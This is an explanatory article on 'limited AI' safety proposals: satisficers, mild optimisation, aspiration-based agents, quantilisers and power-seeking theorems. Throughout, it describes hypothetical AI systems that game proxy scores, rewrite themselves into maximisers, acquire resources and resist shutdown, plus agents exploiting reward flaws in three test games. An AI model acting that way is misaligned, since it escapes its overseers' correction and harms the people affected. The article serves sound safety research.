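# Limited AI as a safety strategy: weak optimisation, separate checkers and restricted domains

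## Genies, wishes and the case for a limited AI

Limited AI is a family of proposals in AI safety for building a powerful system without first working out exactly which goals to give it. Most alignment research aims to make an AI's goals match those of the people it serves. Designers of a limited AI assume that the goals will be at least slightly wrong, and restrict the system so that the error does little damage. They might make it search less hard for good results, pass its plans to a separate judge, or confine it to one subject. The idea developed in the 2000s and 2010s around imagined machines far more intelligent than people. Researchers have since applied parts of it to language models, the systems behind today's chatbots.

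Much of the vocabulary comes from folk tales. *AIs as Modern Genies*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's site, describes two stories in which a wish comes true exactly as worded. Tithonus received immortality without youth, and the sorcerer's apprentice enchanted a broom that fetched water until the house flooded.

### The Outcome Pump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the author of much early writing on AI risk, published a modern version in 2007. His genie is the Outcome Pump, a mindless device containing a small time machine. The user sets the probability that the device will reset time after each possible outcome. If the user chooses 99% for heads and 1% for tails and then flips a coin, heads avoids a reset 1% of the time and tails 99% of the time, so even odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. The user can also ask for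 as much of something as possible. With a reset probability of 99.999999% for a payout of $10 and 99.99999% for $100, the larger payout is ten times as likely to avoid a reset.

The user sits in a wheelchair outside a burning building with their mother inside. The pump can't process English, so the user identifies her with a photograph and makes the reset probability fall as she gets further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body through the air, quickly increasing that distance. The pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and every wish automatically makes a reset nearly certain if the user presses it. But a flaming beam kills the user before they can press it, so the button has no more effect than if the user were content with the outcome.

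Patching the wish doesn't help much. If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. The user cares about her life, her health and her state of mind, and would accept the death of the family dog, but only reluctantly. Each patch adds one more of these judgements to the wish, but Yudkowsky concluded that a wish is safe only if it contains all of them. A genie that shared every one of its owner's judgements would be safe, but it would hardly need a wish. With most other genies, no wish is safe. He made an exception for genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent, and work on limited AI is an attempt to make that kind useful.

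A reader who has used a chatbot may object that it knows what "get my mother out" means. Yudkowsky has replied that the story is about how much detail human values contain, all of which has to get into the system's goals. A system could know what people mean and still pursue something else. Another objection is that each patch makes a disaster harder to bring about, so enough patches might put it beyond the machine's abilities. But the same few people write all the patches and share the same blind spots, so a trick that gets round one may get round the rest. Whether enough patches would prevent a disaster depends a good deal on how hard the machine searches.

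### What a hard search does to a score

Theorists usually describe a choice under uncertainty by its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example with five outcomes, ranked from A (worst) to E (best). One gamble offers a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D; the other offers a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. We can't tell which is better from the ranking alone. If the outcomes are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both gambles have an expected utility of 2.4. If E is worth 5 instead, the second gamble is better, at 3.0 to 2.4.

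An agent that always takes the option with the highest expected score is a maximiser. In practice the score is a proxy, a number that only approximates what the designers want, such as a person's distance from the burning building when the aim is to rescue them. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a proxy tends to stop tracking the real aim once people or machines optimise it hard. Schools that compete on exam results, for example, start teaching to the exam. Among the ordinary ways out of a fire, further away is safer, and this stops being true only at distances that no fire crew would produce.

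How hard a system pushes has a rough unit. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, counts the outcomes at least as good as the one the system achieved, divides by the number of possible outcomes, and takes the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal:

optimisation power in bits = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least this good)

Reaching the second best of eight outcomes takes log₂(8 ÷ 2) = 2 bits of optimisation, and reaching the best of 1,024 takes 10. Each extra bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached.

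In the fire example, suppose there are 1,024 equally likely ways for the mother to leave the building, and the gas main blows up only in the one that takes her furthest. A random pick has a 1 in 1,024 chance of causing the explosion. Picking at random from the furthest half, which is one bit of selection, raises the chance to 1 in 512. With the score unchanged, five bits of selection raise it to 1 in 32, and ten make the explosion certain.

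The unit has two faults. First, it depends on what would have happened by default. Another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so the same taco counts for more bits in the desert. Second, it ignores how much better one outcome is than the next. To fix this, the post measures every utility from the worst possible outcome, but then anyone can shrink the result towards zero by adding a catastrophe that has no chance of happening. The post ends without a satisfactory measure. Bits are still useful for comparing searches over the same set of options, as in the fire example, but much less useful for comparing machines in general.

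A hard search also tends to find the same intermediate steps whatever the goal, a pattern called instrumental convergence. A machine for making paperclips and a machine for curing cancer would both do better with more money and computing power, and worse if somebody switched them off. Either could come into conflict with people without bearing them any ill will. The beam that killed the pump's user is a small example, since almost any wish is more likely to be fulfilled if nobody can cancel it.

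### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted advanced AIs into four types. The table follows two guides to his chapter, Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014) and its sequel *Superintelligence 16*. The calculator example is Bostrom's. A reader of the first guide proposed the robot and the trading system, and the Google Maps example comes from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk.

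| Type | What it does | Modest present-day example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | Answers questions and does nothing else | Pocket calculator |
| Genie | Carries out one high-level command, then waits for another | Industrial robot |
| Sovereign | Acts on its own, possibly towards distant goals | Automated trading system |
| Tool | Works without any design for goal-directed behaviour | Google Maps |

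Bostrom argues that each type of AI could more or less imitate the others, so the types differ in how people might keep control of them rather than in what they could ultimately do. Yudkowsky argued long ago that even an oracle, which looks like the safest type, finds good answers through a powerful search over everything it could learn and everything it could reply. A genie can offer a preview of its plan before it acts, but Grace doubts that this helps much when the genie has misunderstood its owner's values, because it must reduce a complicated future to a short summary and can't know which details the owner would hate.

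The fullest case for the genie is in *Task-directed AGI*, a page in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment theory. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) A genie, or task AI, can stop to ask its users questions, needs only enough power for its current task, and works on tasks that end. Describing one task safely, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, is also probably easier than describing everything people value. The page describes the gain as a reduction in difficulty from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It lists moral hazard as the obvious drawback, since whoever controls an obedient genie faces a new temptation to misuse it with every order.

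Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues with Yudkowsky below that page over whether the genie's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Christiano imagines a copy of the genie that usually predicts what its user would order and only occasionally asks. If the predictions are accurate, the copy fails badly only where the real genie would have failed too. He thinks most wrong predictions would lead to ordinary mistakes rather than catastrophe. The real genie needs a person for every medium-term decision. Some of those decisions require advice from further AIs that also need people, so the human effort could grow exponentially.

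Yudkowsky answers that a cautious genie could make a burrito without being able to predict what people would think of AI burrito-making in the long run, and that this makes it much easier to build safely. He also doubts that Christiano has a design in which only a wrong prediction could kill the user. The search might find a fatal plan that the user would approve by mistake, and the AI would then predict that "yes" correctly. They did not settle the disagreement, which is about how a strong search affects human approval when plans are scored by it. Christiano is surely right, though, that questions use up the user's attention and that a genie that has to ask about everything is slow.

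### Where to put the limit

One way to limit an AI is to weaken its search. As the calculation with 1,024 exits shows, a weaker search is less likely to land on the one exit where the score is wrong. Some designs therefore give the AI a task it can finish, or let it choose only among ordinary options.

The Regret Button let the user judge the result, but it was a poor check because the search for futures in which the mother was far away also covered futures in which the user was dead and couldn't press it. Designs with a separate checker divide the work between an inventor, which comes up with plans or answers, and a checker, which may be another program or a person. They try to keep the inventor from gaining anything by fooling the checker.

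A domain restriction limits what a system may act on or know about. A pump wired only to the building's doors could not have affected the gas main. Similarly, an AI might work on chemistry without learning anything about human psychology.

A design can combine these limits. Karnofsky's *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on Cold Takes, describes AIs that are unambitious, narrow or short-sighted. Short-sighted AIs would have aims that reach only a few hours ahead, so they would have no reason to behave well now in order to gain power later. Karnofsky also compares asking a programming system for the code that a particular person would write in its place with asking for whatever code achieves a goal, including code much better than a person could produce. The first instruction leaves far less room for surprises, but he guesses that in a competitive world people will get more done with the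 second.

A restriction must therefore hold under pressure and still leave the system useful. The pressure can come from a stronger search, from an inventor that does better by getting past its checker, or from owners who would earn more without the limit. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. For example, Arbital's *Pivotal act* describes a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, which is perfectly safe but not useful.

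### How useful is useful enough?

Arbital argues that a limited AI matters only if it can perform a pivotal act, an event that decisively settles the future in humanity's favour or drastically improves the odds, because a harmless AI does nothing to stop somebody else from building a harmful one. The page compares AI development to dealing from a deck that contains a few aces, the superintelligences, until one turns up. Preventing every hostile superintelligence would qualify as a pivotal act, but curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis would not. Another pivotal act would be copying fifty researchers into computers and running them at 10,000 times normal speed, which would give each about fourteen months of thought per hour to spend on alignment.

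The demand nearly rules out limited AI. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes with approval a passage in which Yudkowsky says that nobody has found a pivotal act weak enough to be safe because none exists. His reason is that anything able to stop every other AGI is too powerful to be harmless.

Many researchers reject the demand itself. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Andrew Critch (2022) argues against its most aggressive form, the plan that the first team with a safe AGI should forcibly shut down all the others. He argues that a team with that plan would frighten its rivals into racing and would struggle to work with outsiders or trust its own new staff. Supporters of the plan also assume that the developers must do everything themselves, when they could show alarming capabilities to neutral and influential people and get help with regulation. Critch accepts that humanity should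 have ways to destroy dangerous hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to plan them. He reported that he had met at least a dozen people who seriously favoured the plan, but that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not appear to. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposes that many people and institutions bring about the change through many separate acts.

If he is right, a limited AI can be worth building even if it can't save the world by itself. Karnofsky lists more modest jobs for one: researching how to make less limited systems safe, demonstrating the dangers convincingly, and fixing security holes that a dangerous AI might otherwise exploit. He points out that an AI able to do safety research could probably also help build bigger and more capable AIs, so its owners would have to choose to use it for safety research.

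## An AI given a task that can be finished

Suppose someone orders a genie, or task AI, to paint one car pink. They want it to paint the car and then stop. In Arbital's *Mild optimization*, Yudkowsky calls this behaviour mild optimisation, meaning that the AI searches only hard enough to find an adequate result. Whether the AI finishes depends on how it chooses between plans, and the obvious ways of writing the order don't make it stop.

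### A score that can't go above 1

The simplest version gives the AI a score of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds nothing to that score, but the AI might still paint one in case the first burns, because a maximiser chooses the plan with the highest expected score, which here is the probability of success. A plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing a pink car therefore beats one with a 0.999 chance. The AI might also add another coat to the first car and guard them both. If turning all the matter within reach into pink cars makes it very slightly more likely that at least one exists, that plan has the highest expected score.

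Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* illustrates the same problem with the sorcerer's apprentice. In Disney's version, Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1pm. The job is limited in space and time, and the top score is easy to reach. But even when the cauldron looks full, the broomstick's cameras could be faulty or its memory corrupt. By Cromwell's rule, a reasoner should never assign a probability of exactly 1 to something that could conceivably be false. Another bucket always makes it slightly more probable that the cauldron is full enough, so the broomstick keeps pouring and floods the workshop. More generally, if for every plan there is a slightly better one that takes slightly more energy, a maximiser will use all the energy it can get.

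The Outcome Pump went wrong because distance from a building was a bad proxy for a rescue. Here the score matches the owner's request quite accurately, but the machine still puts an absurd amount of effort into the task because there is no penalty for doing more.

### Accepting anything above 0.95

Another approach keeps the score but changes how the agent chooses a plan. A satisficer, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon, accepts any plan whose expected score passes a threshold, such as 0.95. One ordinary paint job probably passes. All passing plans are equally acceptable, so the agent has no endless series of improvements to pursue, and Arbital counts the order as a real task under this rule.

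But a plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also meets the threshold, so the threshold allows extreme plans as well as mild ones. The broomstick could fill the cauldron sensibly, flood the workshop, or fill the cauldron and destroy the world after 1pm. The threshold also doesn't limit the agent's inner workings, where some subroutine might still save memory "as far as possible".

If the score has no upper limit, a threshold on its average can also let through plans that almost always fail. For example, a satisficer that requires an expected total of nine paperclips could accept a gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected total is ten, even though it would almost certainly end up with none.

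The best-known objection to satisficers comes from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. His *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) considers an agent that can rewrite itself. A maximiser always takes the decision with the highest expected score and a satisficer sometimes doesn't, so a maximiser's expected score is at least as high. A satisficer can therefore try to pass its threshold by turning itself into a maximiser, which is the easier route if the task is complicated and the rewriting is simple. An agent that can't change its own code could build a maximiser as a helper, which might carry on after the job was done.

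A reader of the post objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. Another supplied a case in which it does have one. Sally the Satisficer has a target of nine paperclips and goes on a game show, which begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those she gets ten. Sally knows that she won't refuse nine, because nine meets her target. So before the toss she expects:

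- as a satisficer, ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5 paperclips
- as a maximiser, ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9 paperclips

Only the maximiser reaches the target, so she rewrites herself.

The example is contrived, and it works only because Sally decides move by move. If she could choose a whole strategy in advance and stick to it, she would plan to refuse the nine. That avoids the rewriting, but it makes her behave exactly as a maximiser would. Other readers wanted to build the satisfaction into the score itself, so that paperclips beyond the ninth are worth nothing. Armstrong replied that this makes the agent a maximiser with a bounded score, and the pink car example illustrates what such an agent may do.

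Arbital calls an agent reflectively consistent if it approves of its own way of deciding, and reflectively stable if it also wouldn't replace that way of deciding or build a successor with a different one. It describes satisficers as consistent but not stable, because a satisficer would accept building another satisficer but might equally accept building a maximiser. Armstrong (2017) argues in *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* that satisficers aren't even consistent, because in some situations they prefer to become maximisers. Sally's case supports him, since she can't approve of staying as she is when that would leave her half a paperclip short. When staying the same does meet the threshold, Arbital's description is right, and the danger is only that the agent has no reason to avoid becoming or building a maximiser.

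Banning self-modification wouldn't be enough. At many steps of its reasoning, an agent could just as easily take the top-ranked answer as a random good one. Even a thermostat pushes part of the world towards a chosen state. A sufficiently clever and lazy person might build an AI to do their chores because that takes less effort than doing them. Arbital's remedy is to count the optimisation done by anything the agent builds against the agent's own limit, but nobody there offers a way to measure it. The page describes quantilisers, which choose at random among the better options, as some progress, because a quantiliser isn't equally content to rewrite itself as a maximiser.

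### Low impact

Low impact is a natural companion to mild optimisation, and means carrying out the task while changing as little else as possible. An AI can have either property without the other. A low-impact AI that is still a maximiser would paint the car and then do everything it could to push its side effects towards zero. Somebody has to define "side effects" with a formula, and an AI that minimises the formula to the twentieth decimal place is likely to find any flaw in it. Yudkowsky remarks elsewhere on Arbital that a naive version ends with the AI rearranging the whole universe to minimise "impact".

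A mild optimiser that doesn't account for impact could also go wrong, because a mild search wouldn't rule out a plan that took very little effort and happened to turn the galaxies pink. Arbital therefore recommends combining a small, achievable goal, a penalty on impact and a mild search. With a mild search, a small flaw in the impact measure is less likely to matter. Arbital still advises designers to make each part as sound as they can, without relying on the others.

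### Aiming at a number

Satisficers get into trouble partly because a goal of "at least 0.95" allows anything above 0.95. In *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and colleagues (2024) study agents that aim to hit a number, called an aspiration, rather than exceed it. The agent tracks some quantity, such as the apples in a household or the average temperature of the Earth, and tries to make its expected total equal the aspiration, so more isn't better. A household that eats 21 apples a week and likes to keep five in reserve would set the aspiration at 21 + (5 − x), where x is the number it has now.

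The difficulty is that most tasks take several steps, with luck in between, so the agent has to pass the target along. Their example is a shopping trip. The agent can walk to the market, which always works, or take public transport, which arrives before closing time with probability 2/3. It can also stay at home. At the market it can buy three apples or six. Working backwards from the end gives the range of averages that each choice can still achieve:

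| Choice at home | Lowest expected total | Highest expected total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walk | 3 | 6 |
| Public transport | 2 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

The agent then repeats four steps until the task ends.

1. For each possible action it sets a target. This is the current target if the action's range includes it, and otherwise the nearest end of the range.
2. It picks one action whose target is no higher than the current one, and another whose target is no lower.
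3. It chooses between them at random, with the odds set so that their targets average out to the current one.
4. Once it sees the result, it sets a new target at the same relative position in the range now open to it.

Suppose the aspiration is 2.5 apples. The agent might choose randomly between staying at home (target 0) and walking (target 3). It walks with probability 5/6 and then buys three apples, so the expected number is 5/6 × 3 = 2.5. Or it might take public transport, whose range of 2 to 4 includes 2.5, a quarter of the way up. If it reaches the market, where the range is 3 to 6, it sets its new target a quarter of the way up that range, at 3.75. It reaches the market with probability 2/3, so the expected number is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5 again.

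Heitzig and colleagues prove that the expected total equals the aspiration exactly if the agent's model of the world predicts correctly and the aspiration lies within the range achievable at the start. The theorem also assumes that the world has finitely many states, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that no state ever recurs. The proof works backwards from the end of the task, where no error is possible. At each earlier point, the odds in step 3 make the average equal the current target. Because the rescaling in step 4 is linear, averaging the new targets over everything that might happen gives back the old one.

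This guarantee covers only the average outcome, which can meet the aspiration even when each possible outcome is terrible. The same post describes a much cruder agent that meets its aspiration just as exactly by tossing a weighted coin once and then either maximising or minimising for the rest of the task. If asked to restore the pre-industrial climate, this agent might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

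The better algorithm gives designers more choice, because many plans usually hit a moderate target, while only one or a few achieve the maximum of a score. Designers can use other criteria to choose among those plans. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, extend the method to several quantities at once, such as ten apples or oranges in total for at most one euro each. They suggest favouring actions that resemble a default policy, perhaps one learned from watching people do similar work, and avoiding any state from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable, whether through an internal fault or on purpose. They advise against minimising measures of deviation or unpredictability outright, for much the same reason that Arbital warns against an all-out search for low impact. They would have the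 agent choose at random instead, with safer actions more likely.

The method also needs fairly little computation. The amount grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states, and polynomially with the number of quantities. One part, the search for suitable reference plans, has no proven bound, but Dima and colleagues found in simulations that the number of rounds it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of quantities.

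An agent like this would normally miss its aspiration if it built a maximiser to do the shopping, because a maximiser of apples would buy too many. That is an advantage over the satisficer. But it doesn't prove reflective stability, because SatisfIA, the project behind this work, for now treats the agent as entirely separate from its environment, so the agent in the theorem cannot rewrite itself.

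The project also requires people to write the decision rule by hand, rather than let it emerge from training, so that they know its properties in advance. This excludes any agent that consists of a single large neural network, as today's language models usually do. Developers of such models have to train or instruct them to stay within a task and then test whether they do.

### Seeking power without maximising

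Section 1 described instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to favour the same steps, such as staying switched on. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove that many ways of making decisions besides maximising also have this problem.

They illustrate the idea with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the game can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, he survives and gets a cherry, or he survives and gets an apple. Assigning the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings in every possible order gives six goals. A maximiser chooses death only when death is worth 10, so it survives under four of the six goals. A minimiser, which picks the worst ending, also survives under four. A satisficer that picks at random among endings worth at least 3 always survives when death is worth 0, and survives half the time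 otherwise. Averaged over the six goals, all three agents survive two times in three, the same rate as an agent that picks an ending at random. This is because Pac-Man is alive in two of the three endings, and none of the agents' rules favours a particular ending regardless of its value.

Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable if changing its goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose the outcomes that require survival or resources contain n copies of the set that doesn't, meaning that swapping labels turns that set into any of the copies. Then, for any goal, at least n times as many of its reshuffled versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. The result covers every rule that chooses only by the expected scores of the available outcomes. It covers satisficing, taking the best of several random draws, choosing at random with better outcomes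 more likely, and quantilising from a uniform distribution over outcomes.

The theorem's "most goals" means most reshufflings of a goal, and people don't choose tasks by reshuffling. Someone who wants a pink car has picked an unusual goal that an agent can achieve without much power. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that the theorem doesn't prove that anyone will build a power-seeking AI. It doesn't apply to a rule that can't be retargeted, such as one that always makes the same choice. They also find it less worrying when a rule can be redirected only between immediate actions, which is like turning a steering wheel at random and doesn't take the competence needed to drive to a randomly chosen destination. The philosopher David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* goes further and challenges the underlying idea that power is an instrumentally convergent goal.

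Still, the theorem undermines the hope that accepting "good enough" outcomes alone removes the pull towards power. Turner and Tadepalli also expect the problem to grow as AI systems become more capable. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an early learning algorithm, DQN, never got out of the first room, so no choice of reward could have sent it elsewhere. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, could reach much more of the game, so it was far easier to redirect by changing the reward.

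The theorem applies only partly to an aspiration-based agent if its safety criteria measure something other than expected scores, such as how much control a plan would give the agent. The agent's safety then depends on those criteria. A finishable task can also be far too large. An agent told to make exactly a trillion paperclips has a definite stopping point, but people would probably want to switch it off long before then, and it would do better at its task if they couldn't.

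### Asking people, and obeying them

If no formula reliably keeps a task small, the agent's users can check its plans. Christiano thinks this would take far too much human effort, so he would have the AI predict most of the users' answers (section 1). In the same discussion, Yudkowsky concedes this would work if the predictions were accurate, but he doubts they would be accurate in the cases that matter.

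In one of his examples, a person can look into ten barrels and the AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the person says "red". From this evidence, the AI could reasonably predict "red" for the tenth, but that barrel holds white balls, and the mistake is obvious to anyone who can see inside. The barrels stand for questions of value, in which a new case may differ from the old ones in ways that earlier answers don't reveal.

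In another example, the user would make some vital remark in about one round of orders in every hundred. Predicting that they won't make it is sensible in any single round, but an AI that always predicts the most likely response will omit the remark from all hundred, which could be disastrous. If the chance is 1% in each round, independently, a real user would make the remark at least once in a hundred rounds about 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Sampling responses in their true proportions would fix this fault, but it wouldn't help with the barrels.

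Yudkowsky would instead tell the genie to avoid needless effects and to report any large ones it expects, so that a person can check them. It would waste some effort avoiding harmless effects and ask some unnecessary questions, but it wouldn't need to know everything that people consider harmful. Christiano doubts that this is any easier, because he doesn't see how to specify it without predicting what the user would object to. He also thinks that a strictly superhuman AI wouldn't need actual human involvement, since people help only where they can do something that the AI can't. Yudkowsky would still want people involved, because he thinks a machine can't work out the answers to some questions about values unless it already has the right starting point.

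Better predictions and tighter limits don't stop people from giving harmful orders. Users of an obedient genie may be tempted to misuse it each time they give an order. Arbital notes that a sovereign's makers face temptation mainly while they are building it, when they may not yet hold any special power over others. Shutting down a rival's power station for one night is a small task that can be finished, so a mild, low-impact genie could carry it out neatly.

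## Quantilisers, which choose at random among the better options

A satisficer accepts any plan that passes its threshold, and its rule does not make extreme plans unlikely. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser, an agent that chooses by weighted lottery. It starts from a base distribution, a source of options that its designers trust to be mostly harmless. In an example from *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of her work, the distribution weights each action by how likely a person would be to take it.

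The quantiliser ranks these options by expected score, keeps the best-scoring fraction q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its probability in the base distribution. An option that people choose twice as often is therefore twice as likely to be picked. With q = 0.1, the quantiliser draws from the best 10%. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser over the options the base distribution contains.

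Take the pink car again, with the probability of success as the score and an invented base distribution of four plans:

| Plan | Probability in the base distribution | Score | Probability with q = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seize every paint factory | 0.000001 | 0.999999 | 0.00001 |
| Hire a paint shop | 0.049999 | 0.995 | 0.49999 |
| Use a spray gun | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Use a brush | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0 |

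The two best plans make up 5% of the base distribution. The quantiliser keeps the top 10%, so it takes the other 5% from the spray gun's share. Dividing each kept share by 0.1 gives the last column. A maximiser would always seize the factories, and a satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 might choose any of the four plans. The quantiliser seizes the factories once in 100,000 attempts.

Picking at random from the furthest half of the 1,024 exits, as in Section 1, is quantilising with q = 1/2. In general, a quantiliser applies about log₂(1/q) bits of optimisation, so q = 0.1 gives a little over three bits.

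### The limit on hidden harm

Write D(a) for the probability of option a in the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantiliser. Options below the cut get 0, options above it get D(a)/q, and an option on the cut gets something in between. So for every option:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let h(a) be the harm that option a does and the score leaves out. This harm is never negative. If it averages at most k under the base distribution, then:

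average harm under the quantiliser = Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ Σ D(a)h(a)/q ≤ k/q

A disaster that comes up once in a million draws from the base distribution therefore comes up at most once in 10,000 draws from the quantiliser at q = 0.01. The designers don't need to know h(a), because the inequality holds for every possible harm. They only need to be right that people acting normally do little harm on average. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. Someone who searched the whole heap for the best apple by a flawed standard might pick the rotten one.

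Taylor also proved that no other rule gets a higher average score under the same limit. If a rule gave some option a more probability than D(a)/q, an adversary could put all the harm on that option while keeping the base distribution's average harm at k, and the rule's average harm would exceed k/q. So a rule that keeps average harm within k/q, however the harm is distributed, must give each option a no more than D(a)/q. The highest-scoring such rule gives the best option all the probability allowed, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This happens after the best fraction q of the base distribution, so the rule is a quantiliser.

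In *Another view of quantilizers* (2016), Taylor describes the score as an estimate of true value that doesn't overestimate much on average across the base distribution. Her agent prepares for an adversary who has chosen where the estimate is wrong. The agent can also do nothing, and does so if no quantiliser can guarantee a result better than zero.

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Tom Everitt and colleagues apply the same defence to agents whose reward signal is wrong in some situations, perhaps because of a faulty sensor. In the simplest version, the agent explores until it has visited every situation, then stays in one chosen at random from those with a high enough reward reading. A maximiser would choose the situation with the highest reading, which may well be false. If 100 situations qualify and 3 of them have false readings, the random choice has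 only a 3% chance of picking one of those 3. Everitt and colleagues recommend this method for agents that can't check their rewards against better evidence, such as stories or a supervisor's verdict given in another situation.

A quantiliser keeps the highest-scoring options, even though they are the most suspicious, because under Taylor's assumptions the harm could be anywhere. Removing them would lower the average score without improving the guarantee. But if the designers know that the score's errors grow quickly near the top, removing them can be the better choice.

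### When the score leaves out good things too

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019), by Ryan Carey of Oxford University, drops the assumption made so far that the score omits only harm. It poses what Carey calls a robust reward problem. An option's true performance is the sum of an explicit reward, which the designers wrote down, and a hidden reward, which they didn't. The agent has human demonstrations and a guarantee that their hidden reward averages at least −k. The aim is to find the strategy with the best worst-case performance.

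Carey's post *When to use quantilization* (2019) explains the intuition behind the condition on demonstrations. A teacher may forget to account for some possible failures in the reward, but shouldn't forget the ones they often commit themselves.

Suppose first that no option has a hidden reward above some limit c. A quantiliser then guarantees:

performance ≥ average explicit reward − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

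The last term accounts for hidden bonuses on the options the quantiliser discards, which can offset harm in the ones it keeps. Take k = 1, c = 1 and q = 0.1. If the discarded 90% of demonstrations each carry a bonus of 1, the remaining 10% could each carry a hidden reward of −19, and the overall average would still be −1. With no hidden bonuses, the worst possible average for the remaining 10% would be −10.

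For this case Carey extends Taylor's theorem and shows that no strategy has a better guarantee than the best quantiliser. A strategy that ever picks an action absent from the demonstrations can do unlimited harm. The same is true of an agent that maximises a weighted sum of explicit reward and similarity to people, if it settles on one action from a continuous range. Any single action in such a range has zero probability in the demonstrations, and an adversary could attach unlimited harm to it.

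The theorem doesn't fix q, and the best value depends on the rewards. Suppose the explicit rewards in the base distribution run evenly from 0 to 100, hidden rewards are never positive, and k = 0.5:

| q | Average explicit reward | Worst average hidden loss | Guaranteed performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |

Moving from 0.1 to 0.01 adds a visible 4.5 points but takes 40.5 points off a guarantee that nobody can observe directly. Demski and Garrabrant warn in *Embedded Agency* that lowering the setting seems to improve performance while it raises the risk, perhaps until a sudden failure. If all the explicit rewards were equal, lowering it would gain nothing and imitation would be best.

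Carey's other two cases are unfavourable to the quantiliser. If hidden losses can't exceed c on any option but hidden bonuses have no limit, a maximiser guarantees the highest explicit reward minus c, and an imitator guarantees the average explicit reward minus k. No strategy guarantees more than the better of the two. Carey states a stronger theorem, but his proof supports only this version. The adversary can put a huge bonus on an option that the agent rarely picks, which keeps the demonstrations' average above −k while every other option carries the maximum loss. A quantiliser that discards the option with the bonus then suffers the full loss without even getting the highest explicit reward.

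If hidden rewards can be arbitrarily high or low, only imitating people exactly gives any guarantee. Any other strategy picks some option more often than people do and another less often. An adversary can then attach an enormous loss to the first option and an offsetting bonus to the second, without changing the average reward of the demonstrations.

Carey thinks this is the right model for an AI with a fully general, autonomous task, because its actions could have astronomical benefits or harms. Taylor had raised a related worry that nearly all ordinary actions may be very good or very bad because of remote side effects, which cancel out on average. A quantiliser changes the mix of actions, so it could keep most of the harm and lose the benefit that used to balance it.

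For narrower tasks, *When to use quantilization* lists four conditions for using a quantiliser. Doing modestly better than a person must be enough. Everything important must be in either the reward or the demonstrations. The AI mustn't make large unseen benefits rarer, and the explicit reward must vary enough to make departing from imitation worthwhile. Carey considered it an open question whether any realistic and important task meets all four, and he looked to experiments for an answer.

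### Three games

Carey built three test games, each with a misleading explicit reward.

- In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach the finish line quickly. Its explicit reward is how far right it is at each step, and an agent trained to maximise that stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing.
- In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot should travel far and stay up for a long time. Its explicit reward is how far it leans forward at the ankle, and the maximising agent leaned forward and fell over.
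- In Video Pinball, the explicit reward is the game's own score. Carey supposes that the designer dislikes a trick in which the player traps the ball between two bumpers and nudges the table to keep it there. The maximising agent used the trick.

People played the games to provide the base distributions, producing 901 demonstrations for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. (Carey's breakdown of the Hopper figure, 1,462 by himself and 2,273 by a student volunteer, adds up to 3,735.) To make a quantiliser, Carey ranked the demonstrations by explicit reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to copy them. The imitator was a network trained to copy all the demonstrations.

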